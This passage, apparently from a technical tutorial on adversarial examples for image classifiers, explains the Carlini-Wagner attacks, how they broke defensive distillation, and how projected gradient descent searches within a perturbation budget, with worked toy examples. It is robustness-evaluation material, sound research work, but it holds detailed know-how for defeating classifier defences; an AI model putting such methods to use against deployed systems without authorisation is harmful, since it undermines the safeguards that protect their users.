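| f₂: probability gap, cut off at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.97 (83%) | 3.49 (83%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| f₃: smoothed probability gap | 4.54 (77%) | 4.07 (81%) | 3.76 (82%) | 3.47 (44%) |
| f₄: target's shortfall from probability 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 6.52 | 7.53 | 4.03 (55%) |
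| f₅: a logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 | 2.20 | 1.94 | 3.58 |
| f₆: logit gap, cut off at 0 (margin loss) | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 3.47 |
| f₇: smoothed logit gap | 1.96 | 2.21 | 1.94 | 3.53 |

The average distances leave out failed attacks, which makes losses that often fail look better than they are. With a random target, f₂ has a lower average than the margin loss (3.22 versus 3.47), but it succeeded on only 44% of instances, presumably the easier ones.

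Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy (f₁) the worst performer of the seven functions, but in their own results f₂, f₃ and f₄ all needed larger perturbations for the easiest target and often failed with the tanh method. Two of the printed formulas must also contain errors. The formula for f₁ has the wrong sign, so minimising it would push the model away from the target. The formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of 2F_t − 2, which is never positive. The obvious correction, −log(2F_t), differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and would have given the same results as f₁, so it is unclear which function they ran.

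Their explanation for the poor losses concerns scale. Gradient descent stalls where the two terms pull equally hard, which for the squared distance means

2‖δ‖ = c ‖∇f‖

A fixed c works well only if the gradient of f stays about the same size along the path from the original image to the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner checked this by moving in a straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial version. The target's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), so its probability followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. They estimated the gradient at about 2⁻²⁰, roughly one millionth, around the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example.

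For f₄, whose gradient is that of the probability, no single value of c works both at the start of the attack and near the decision boundary. With c = 1, the attack stalls after moving a distance of about half a millionth. A c of around a million gets it moving, but near the boundary it makes the distance term negligible, so the attack moves in whatever direction lowers the penalty fastest. When Carlini and Wagner searched for c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average for f₄ was 10⁶.

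Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the target's probability, which offsets most of the shrinkage, and the attack with cross-entropy succeeded every time. The toy case suggests a milder problem, which is that cross-entropy gives larger perturbations than necessary. For target B, it first reaches the boundary at c of about 0.151, with δ = (−0.090, 0.183), a length of 0.204 instead of 0.2. The direction is slightly off because the loss also falls when C's probability falls, even though C is not what keeps the image from being classified as B. Cross-entropy also keeps falling after the label has changed, so at c = 1 the minimum is 0.55 from the original image, while the margin loss still gives 0.2.

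### Keeping pixel values valid

The sum must still be minimised under the box constraint, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The simplest method, projected gradient descent, clips the image after every step. The PGD attack uses the same idea to keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, because the momentum does not account for the change to the image. They also tried clipping inside the loss, so that the optimiser's values can go out of range but the model receives only clipped ones. A value far out of range then has no gradient to bring it back.

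Their own choice is a change of variable. The optimiser adjusts a new number wᵢ for each pixel value, and the image is

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result is valid for any w. In the toy case, the image corresponds to w = (0.203, −0.693), and the attack on B moves w to (−0.040, −0.288).

A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so implementations first scale the pixel values very slightly towards mid-grey. *attack_cw.py*, an L∞ version on GitHub based on Carlini's code, rescales the values to run from −1 to 1 and then multiplies them by 0.999999. A black pixel then starts at w = −7.25, where changing w has only about a millionth of its usual effect on the pixel. This could seriously hinder attacks on MNIST images, which are mostly black. The Adam optimiser reduces the problem by dividing each value's step by the recent size of its gradient,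 so a tiny gradient can still produce a step of normal length.

The table gives little reason to prefer the change of variable over projection. With the margin loss, the two methods gave 1.94 and 1.95 for the easiest target, and projection was slightly better for random targets, at 3.41 against 3.47. Clipping inside the loss was consistently worse.

### Running the attack

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good perturbations, but Adam found them much faster. To compare loss functions, they ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value of c, although 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the final result.

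The search for c wraps around this. In *attack_cw.py*, c starts at 0.01 and goes up tenfold until an attack succeeds. After that, the program repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. For target B in the toy case, its default of five tries would be:

1. c = 0.01 fails.
2. c = 0.1 succeeds.
3. c = 0.055 fails.
4. c = 0.0775 fails, with B only 0.03 behind.
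5. c = 0.08875 succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner used 20 tries of 10,000 steps each in their comparison, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. The defaults in *attack_cw.py* are 5 tries of up to 1,000 steps, though its L∞ method repeats those steps many times within each try. Carlini and Wagner also compared the smallest c that works with the best c overall. The smallest c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

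Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, so the L2 attack runs from several random starting points. It draws them from a ball around the original image whose radius is the size of the best perturbation so far. The starting point can matter in cases like the last curved example in the previous section, where DeepFool went 0.8 to the boundary and missed points only 0.387 away. If Carlini-Wagner starts exactly at the image, it moves straight down, needs c = 1.6 to reach the boundary, and also returns 0.8. From a starting point slightly to one side, it reaches a point 0.387 away with any c above 0.2.

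The last step is rounding. The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. In the toy case, the attack targeting B ends at 122.4 and 91.8 on that scale, and rounding to 122 and 92 breaks the tie in B's favour. The attack targeting C ends at 76.5 for the first pixel. Rounding down to 76 gives C the highest score, while rounding up to 77 lifts A's score to 0.906 and undoes the attack. When rounding undoes an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that the search never failed. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly matters for FGSM with changes of 10% of the pixel range. It matters for perturbations as small as Carlini and Wagner's. On ImageNet, their L∞ attack could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

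### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool for finding pixels it can do without. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the loop:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels only.
3. If it succeeds, estimate how much each pixel contributed, by multiplying its change δᵢ by the gradient of f for that pixel.
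4. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and return to step 2.
5. If the L2 attack fails, return the last perturbation that worked.

Each round starts from the previous round's result, which saves most of the computation. Carlini and Wagner note that ranking pixels by δᵢ alone is simpler but changes 1.5 times as many pixels.

Taken literally, the formula that Wiyatno and colleagues give for step 3 freezes the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change. This is the wrong pixel, because a helpful change lowers f and so has a negative product. In the toy attack on B, the products are −0.36 for the first pixel and −0.64 for the second, so the formula freezes the second, which helped more. That leaves B at 0.8, below C's 0.9, so the next round fails and the attack returns a perturbation of both pixels. Comparing magnitudes freezes the first pixel instead, and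 the attack then succeeds by changing only the second pixel by 0.25, giving an L0 size of 1. The code in Carlini (2016), *l0_attack.py*, avoids this problem by using absolute values.

The code also departs from the loop by freezing several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number still changed, or about 6 when 400 pixels are changed. When an attempt fails, the code doubles c and tries again until c passes two million. The attack ends with a set of pixels that it could not reduce further, though this set may not be the smallest possible. Xu, Evans and Qi point out in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that removing pixels this way reverses the procedure of the earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts with no changed pixels and keeps adding the most influential ones.

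### The L∞ attack

The L∞ norm does have a gradient, but only for the largest entry of δ. If two entries are nearly equal, a step that reduces the larger one lets the other grow, the next step does the opposite, and the attack swings back and forth without getting anywhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all entries of the perturbation below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current perturbation. The search ends when the attack no longer succeeds.

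The formula needs |δᵢ| because the printed version, which uses δᵢ, doesn't limit how much a pixel can darken. Wiyatno and colleagues also omit the absolute value. In the toy attack on B, the printed version would allow δ = (−0.3, 0.025) because its only positive entry is tiny, even though its L∞ size is 0.3 and the best possible is 0.143. Both *attack_cw.py* and Hyperion, a PyTorch library, use the absolute value. *attack_cw.py* also lowers τ directly to the largest entry whenever that entry is already below τ, and stops once τ is under 1/256, about one step of pixel brightness. Without this shortcut, τ would take 53 rounds to fall from 1 to below 1/256.

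Carlini and Wagner recommend that defenders test against the L2 version of the attack first, because they say a defence that stops it will also stop the other two.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and three colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It changes only the training, using a softmax with a temperature T:

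F(x)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and T = 1 is the ordinary softmax. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, still at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, on those probabilities instead of the true labels.
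4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The second network was meant to learn more from probabilities than from labels. If a badly written 7 gets 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, the network learns that the two digits look alike, and it should overfit less. Papernot and colleagues also showed that the gradient of the softmax contains a factor of 1/T, so for fixed logits a high temperature makes the output less sensitive to the pixels. They expected the lower sensitivity to remain after the return to T = 1, because the weights stay the same, but described this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

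Defensive distillation looked very effective in its original tests, which used JSMA to attack 100 images, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes and changing up to 112 values per image. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM at ε = 0.3, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88% to under 1.5%.

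Papernot and colleagues reported that the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with distillation, compared with 8 images without it. They took this to mean that the network had become smoother, but they were computing in 32-bit arithmetic, which begins to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. Gradients that small reflect the softmax and the number format more than the positions of the decision boundaries.

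#### Why the earlier attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature, 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They measured an average size of 482 on the distilled network, against 5.8 on an ordinary one. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down, and the softmax gives one class a probability of practically 1 and every other class practically 0.

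Multiplying the toy logits by 100 reproduces this. The scores become 180, 80 and 90, and B's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic A's probability rounds to exactly 1, so an attack that works from the probabilities gets a gradient of zero. The boundaries do not move. B trails by 100 instead of 1, but the gradient of the gap is also 100 times as large, so the nearest boundary is still 0.2 away. The Carlini-Wagner attack returns the same (−0.12, 0.16), and only the smallest sufficient c changes, to 0.0008.

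L-BFGS failed on distilled networks because its cross-entropy loss goes through the softmax, which is nearly flat on those networks. Carlini and Wagner got it working again either by giving it the margin loss or by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. JSMA has two variants. Its inventors tested distillation with the one that uses probabilities, which failed because of the same flatness. The variant that uses logits fails because it gives equal importance to changes in all the logits, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, this variant will not change it, and larger logits make such cases worse.

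Carlini and Wagner also attribute DeepFool's failure to the zero gradient of the softmax output. They do not state explicitly which outputs their DeepFool runs used, but the explanation only makes sense if they used the probabilities. Versions that use logits, such as those from CleverHans and GitHub, should not have this problem, because a factor of 100 common to the score gap and the gradient gap cancels. The failure therefore counts against running DeepFool on probabilities, and Carlini and Wagner give no result for running it on logits.

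Carlini and Wagner found that distillation still stopped FGSM after they had divided the logits by T, and wrote that they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that targeted FGSM got past distillation without any of the Carlini-Wagner techniques. The later result fits the mathematics better. When the model is certain of its answer, the gradient of the target's cross-entropy with respect to the logits is +1 for the predicted class and −1 for the target. This gradient disappears only if a program computes the target's probability first and rounds it to 0.

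#### Breaking the defence

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation with a small modification to JSMA. They divided the logits by T, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. Against a distilled MNIST network at T = 100, this raised the success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36 pixels changed on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels, though they concede that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

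Their three new attacks then succeeded on every image. The table gives average sizes for random targets.

| Attack and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L0, MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ perturbations grew by about 80%. But the perturbations were still very small, and distillation gave far less protection than an attack success rate of 5% had suggested. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the L2 perturbation, while JSMA's success rate dropped steeply over the same range.

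*Feature Squeezing* and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) both classify defensive distillation as gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Switching to logits undoes this particular kind of masking. Carlini's *l0_attack.py* requires logits and stops with an error if the model's outputs look like probabilities.

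A different defence might hide the gradients of the logits as well, so Carlini and Wagner proposed a test that needs no gradients from the defended model. An attacker computes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tries them on the defended one. Examples that barely cross the first network's boundary often fail on the second, so the attacker raises κ to push them further across. With κ = 20, the first network must assign the target class a probability at least e²⁰ (about 485 million) times that of any other class.

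They first tried this with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome it by raising κ. According to Xu and colleagues, Papernot and co-workers themselves later concluded that defences that hide gradients can have only limited success, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

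## How does projected gradient descent search within a fixed budget?

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, raises the classifier's loss in small steps. Whenever a step takes the image outside the budget, the attack moves it back in. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

### From one step to many

FGSM computes one gradient and uses the whole budget in one step. Kurakin and colleagues split that step into smaller ones in the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by 1, on the 0–255 scale, in the direction that raises the loss. It then recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again, clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives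 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 36 for a budget of 32. This rule of thumb lets the attack reach the edge of the budget with a moderate amount of computation.

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, has the same update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest image within the budget. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack*, the two methods differ only in their starting point, which is the original image for the basic iterative method and a random point within the budget for PGD. However, Croce and Hein (2020) use the name PGD for both in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The word "descent" is slightly misleading, since the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is equivalent to descent on its negative.

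Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient taken at the original image x instead of at the current image xₜ. If the formula were followed literally, every step would point the same way, and an attack starting at x would end up at the FGSM image. This must be a slip, because the method's advantage comes from recomputing the gradient. Croce and Hein print the gradient at the current image.

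### The step and the projection

The direction of the step depends on the norm. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, choose the vector of size 1 that has the largest dot product with the gradient, because it raises the loss fastest for its size. For L∞ this gives the gradient's signs, as in FGSM, and for L2 it gives the gradient divided by its length. (They also describe it as the projection of the gradient onto the unit ball. That is correct for L2, but under L∞ a projection would leave small entries small instead of turning them into 1 or −1.)

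The projection also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives both forms:

- L∞: clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
- L2: if ‖δ‖₂ is larger than ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂; otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a step has produced δ = (−0.18, 0.24), which has an L2 length of 0.3. The L2 projection shrinks δ to (−0.12, 0.16) without changing its direction. The L∞ projection changes only the entry whose magnitude exceeds 0.2, giving (−0.18, 0.2).

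The result must also be a valid image. Kurakin and colleagues build this into their clipping formula, so a pixel that starts at 3 with a budget of 8 can end up anywhere from 0 to 11. Under L∞, clipping to the budget and then to the valid range gives the nearest image that satisfies both limits. Under L2, rescaling and then clipping also satisfies both limits, but doesn't always give the nearest such image.

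### The two-pixel example

In the toy classifier the image is (0.6, 0.2), the logits are 3x₁, 4x₂ and 0.9, and the true label is A. Darkening the first pixel or brightening the second always raises the loss, so with α = 0.05 every L∞ step is (−0.05, 0.05). Starting from the original image with a budget of 0.15, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Steps taken | Image | Score of A | Score of B | Loss |
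|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.20) | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.25) | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.30) | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.35) | 1.35 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

The third step changes the label to B. With a budget of 0.10, however, the attack reaches the corner of the allowed region, at (0.50, 0.30), after two steps. A third step would take it to (0.45, 0.35), but the projection returns it to the corner, and the model still predicts A.

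When both pixels have moved by s, A leads B by 1 − 7s, so the attack succeeds only if the budget is above 1/7, the distance that the L∞ version of DeepFool found.

Under L2, the nearest boundary is 0.2 away, but the same attack, PGD with cross-entropy started at the original image, changes the label only once the budget reaches about 0.206. Cross-entropy puts slightly too much weight on lowering A's score, because lowering it also raises the probability of C. At a budget of 0.203, the attack therefore settles on an image that the model still labels A, although a successful perturbation exists within the budget.

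### What curvature changes

FGSM with a budget of 0.15 also ends at (0.45, 0.35). The toy logits are linear and the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so recomputing it doesn't change the result.

The curved two-class model on which DeepFool overshot gives a different result. Its score is

f(x) = x₂ − 0.1 − 5(x₁ − 0.5)²

The image (0.52, 0.02) has a score of −0.082, and the attacker has to make the score positive. The gradient is (−0.2, 1), so FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by equal amounts. With a budget of 0.1, it reaches (0.42, 0.12), where the score is still negative, at −0.012. The first pixel has moved well past its best value of 0.5, which offsets part of the gain from the second pixel. FGSM fails on this image at every ε.

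With steps of 0.025, the attack adjusts when the gradient changes direction. The first step moves the first pixel to 0.495, where the sign of its gradient flips, so the next step moves it back to 0.52. The first pixel keeps alternating between these two values while the second increases. After four steps, the image is (0.52, 0.12), the score is 0.018, and the label has changed.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) derives a bound that explains the advantage of short steps. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. An L2 step of length α can then raise the loss by no more than

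α‖g‖ + βα²/2

where g is the gradient before the step. The first term is the gain that a linear model would give, and the second is the most that curvature can add. By the same assumption, curvature can take away at most βα²/2 from a step that the projection leaves unchanged. Since this term grows with the square of the step, dividing a distance ε into K equal steps reduces the total possible error from βε²/2 to βε²/2K.

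Curvature can make a network look safe when it is not. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network partly on images from a one-step attack. At a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. Under the iterative version of the attack, its accuracy was only 3.0%, close to the ordinary network's 1.8%. Training had made one long step ineffective, but a series of short steps still made the network misclassify nearly every image.

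### Step size and number of steps

If the step size times the number of steps is smaller than ε, PGD starting at the original image cannot use its whole budget. In the toy case, two steps of 0.05 leave the label at A with a budget of 0.15, although FGSM succeeds with the same budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM on cybersecurity data with a step size of 0.01 and became stronger with step sizes of at least 0.05. It attributes this to how the data were normalised, but steps that are too short or too few would have the same effect on images.

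A random start can require more movement, since a pixel value that begins at one edge of its range is 2ε from the other edge. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so a pixel value could move at most 14 across a range of 16. Their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size and lowered accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 50.0% for seven steps and 56.1% for FGSM.

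Steps that are too long make the image jump back and forth around the best point. The step size is typically a fixed fraction of the budget, such as the ε/4 and ε/10 used in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026). In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues found that the common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a step size of about ε/10 was never the best choice for any model they had tested over the previous year. They usually start with the Adam optimiser, the margin loss and a step size that shrinks during the attack, then tune these settings for each model. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, adjusts the step size automatically.

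Most attacks that succeed do so in a few steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with a budget ε of 4/255 and steps of ε/4. The median image changed class after three steps, before the attack could have used its whole budget. But some images took thousands of steps, and an attacker cannot tell in advance which images will eventually change class.

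With a fixed step size, the attack often starts cycling through the same images. In the curved example, no perturbation within a budget of 0.075 can change the label. The second pixel stops at 0.095, and the first alternates between 0.52 and 0.495 forever. Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are common when an image withstands the attack. The same image always gives the same gradient, so once an image repeats, further steps only repeat the cycle. Stopping at that point saved up to 96% of the computation and gave exactly the same robust accuracy.

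An attack should also keep the best image it finds, because the last one is not always the most damaging. Gowal and colleagues' algorithm does this. Doldo and colleagues point out that three popular libraries, including CleverHans, run all the steps without checking whether an earlier step has already changed the label.

### Random restarts

An attack that starts at the original image takes the same path every time, so repeating it gives the same result. Random starting points give different paths, and the attacker needs only one of them to succeed.

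The toy classifier shows how much the start can matter. If the attack uses the margin loss instead of cross-entropy, it compares A only with its highest-scoring rival. At the original image that rival is C, with 0.9 against B's 0.8. Brightening the second pixel doesn't reduce A's lead over C, so the attack only darkens the first. With a budget of 0.15 it ends at (0.45, 0.20), where A still leads C by 0.45. If the second pixel starts above 0.225, B is the highest rival, and the attack reaches (0.45, 0.35) and succeeds. A random start meets this condition with probability 5/12, or about 42%, and at least one of five random starts meets it with probability 93%.

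Gowal and colleagues ran a similar test on a million random linear models with three classes and a single input value. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. PGD can therefore get stuck in a local maximum even on linear models, if they have more than two classes.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effects of more steps and more starts on an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples. With a budget of 0.3, the network classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM.

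| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Restarts matter much more for some other models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested logit squeezing, a training method that keeps the logits small. They used the same budget on MNIST, which is 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, and measured accuracy under three versions of PGD:

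| Training | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| On PGD examples | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find, so it looked like a fairly good defence under the usual MNIST settings in the first column.

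When the aim is only to rank models, one start may be enough. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* ranks 20 networks using a ten-step attack and finds a correlation above 0.97 between the rankings from one start and from five. Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the other settings with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

### The loss landscape

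A deep network's loss can have a huge number of local maxima within the budget, and PGD can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues investigated whether it matters which one PGD finds. Using both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, they ran PGD from 10⁵ random starting points on each of several images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising.

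For each image and network, the runs ended with similar losses and no outliers, but they found different perturbations. The distances between the maxima were about what one would expect between random points within the budget, which is an L2 distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, as they nearly always are between unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from there could not have found them.

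From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the image will find much better maxima than PGD does, though they concede that much higher maxima may exist in places that gradients do not lead to. They call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a model which withstands PGD should also withstand every other attack that uses gradients but no higher derivatives. Unlike a universal perturbation, each perturbation that PGD computes is still meant for a single image. They compare the idea to cryptography, where security usually means safety from attackers with limited computing power.

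The conjecture has held up well on the models that inspired it. Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks, and their public leaderboard listed the MNIST network's accuracy as 89.62% under PGD with 100 steps and 50 starts. Gowal and colleagues tuned the attack and ran it with 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts, or up to 1.8 million gradients per image, but this lowered the accuracy only to 88.21%. On the CIFAR-10 network, their best single attack lowered accuracy to 44.03%, compared with 45.21% on the leaderboard.

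However, the similar loss values are a property of those networks, not of PGD. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs for individual MNIST images, using a network trained with a method related to logit squeezing. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above log 10 (about 2.30), which guarantees a wrong answer when there are ten classes, so a handful of restarts would probably have missed them.

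### What the path of an attack reveals

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeded, and two models with the same robust accuracy could behave differently during the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded complete PGD paths to test whether more could be learned from them about a model's robustness. The experiment used a network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained one version of the network on clean images only and two others on a mixture of clean and PGD images, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with a budget of 0.2.

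To measure robust accuracy, Durgule attacked all 10,000 test images with 20 steps of ε/4 from three random starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD images, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD images, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded one path, from a single random start, for each of 3,000 images that the model had classified correctly. Each step's record included the loss, the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, and whether the label had changed. The published comparison uses paths with a budget of 0.1.

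The loss of the model trained on clean images rose sharply, and most of its images changed class at the first step. The two models trained on PGD images had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule recorded the paths at a budget of 0.1, where these two models' robust accuracies are only 2.3 percentage points apart, so one would expect similar loss curves. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness because the two models differ by about 60 points in robust accuracy, but that difference occurs at a budget of 0.2.

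Durgule finds that the step at which the label first changes separates the models most clearly. The failures of the model trained at 0.1 were scattered over the 20 steps, while many images survived the whole attack on the model trained at 0.2. The difference in accuracy appears smaller, since even with three starts, about 85% of the images that the first model initially classified correctly survived, compared with 89% for the second. The share of images that survive all 20 steps is the same as robust accuracy for a single start, so this part of the measure adds no information.

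At the first step, the average cosine between gradients was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2. The second model's gradient pointed in a very different direction after one short step, so a single long step in the original direction would have been a poor attack. Yet this model was slightly more robust than the first at a budget of 0.1 and far more robust at 0.2. The angle indicates how much an attacker gains by recomputing the gradient, but a model whose gradients keep their direction is not necessarily easier or harder to fool. Durgule tested only one small network design on one dataset, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

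## Which label does each attack depend on?

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD all need a label to work out how to change an image, but each uses a different one.

| Attack | Label in the original form | Goal | How to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Predicted label | Make the model stop predicting it | Targeted: always step towards the chosen class |
| Carlini-Wagner | Target label | Make the model output it | Untargeted: attack every wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation, or reverse the loss |
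| PGD | True label | Raise the loss for it | Targeted: lower the loss for the target instead |

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, can run on an unlabelled image because it takes only the image and the classifier as input. The only label in the Carlini-Wagner loss is the target, but Carlini and Wagner require the target to differ from the correct class, so the attacker has to know the true label to choose a target.

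Two images with the same label can need very different perturbations. The toy classifier labels both (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) as A, but DeepFool moves the first by (−0.12, 0.16) towards B and the second by (−0.2, 0) towards C. Perturbations shared by a whole class exist, but none of these attacks computes one.

### Switching between targeted and untargeted attacks

PGD is the easiest to convert, by the same change as for FGSM. If xₖ is the image after k steps, the update for a target t is

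xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t)))

In the toy case with an L∞ budget of 0.15, PGD aimed at B ends at (0.45, 0.35) and succeeds, as the untargeted attack did. Aimed at C, it ends at (0.45, 0.05), where A still leads C by 0.45. Darkening the second pixel lowered B's score, which raises C's probability but doesn't help C overtake A.

A targeted attack can also measure robust accuracy if any wrong answer counts as a success. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 92.7% under targeted PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 93.2% under the untargeted version.

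The thorough way to make Carlini-Wagner untargeted is to run it against every wrong class, which takes nine runs for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. A cheaper way is to reverse the margin loss, so that it falls to zero when any other class catches up with the true label y:

f(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′), −κ )

This needs only one search, but the search can move toward the wrong class. At the toy image, C scores higher than B, so an attack that starts there closes the gap to C and returns (−0.3, 0), which has length 0.3. The best perturbation leads to B and has length 0.2.

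A simple change lets DeepFool use a target, although Papernot and colleagues write that it cannot. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a version that steps towards the target's boundary at every iteration instead of the nearest boundary. With C as the target, the toy image moves by (−0.3, 0), to a point where A and C tie.

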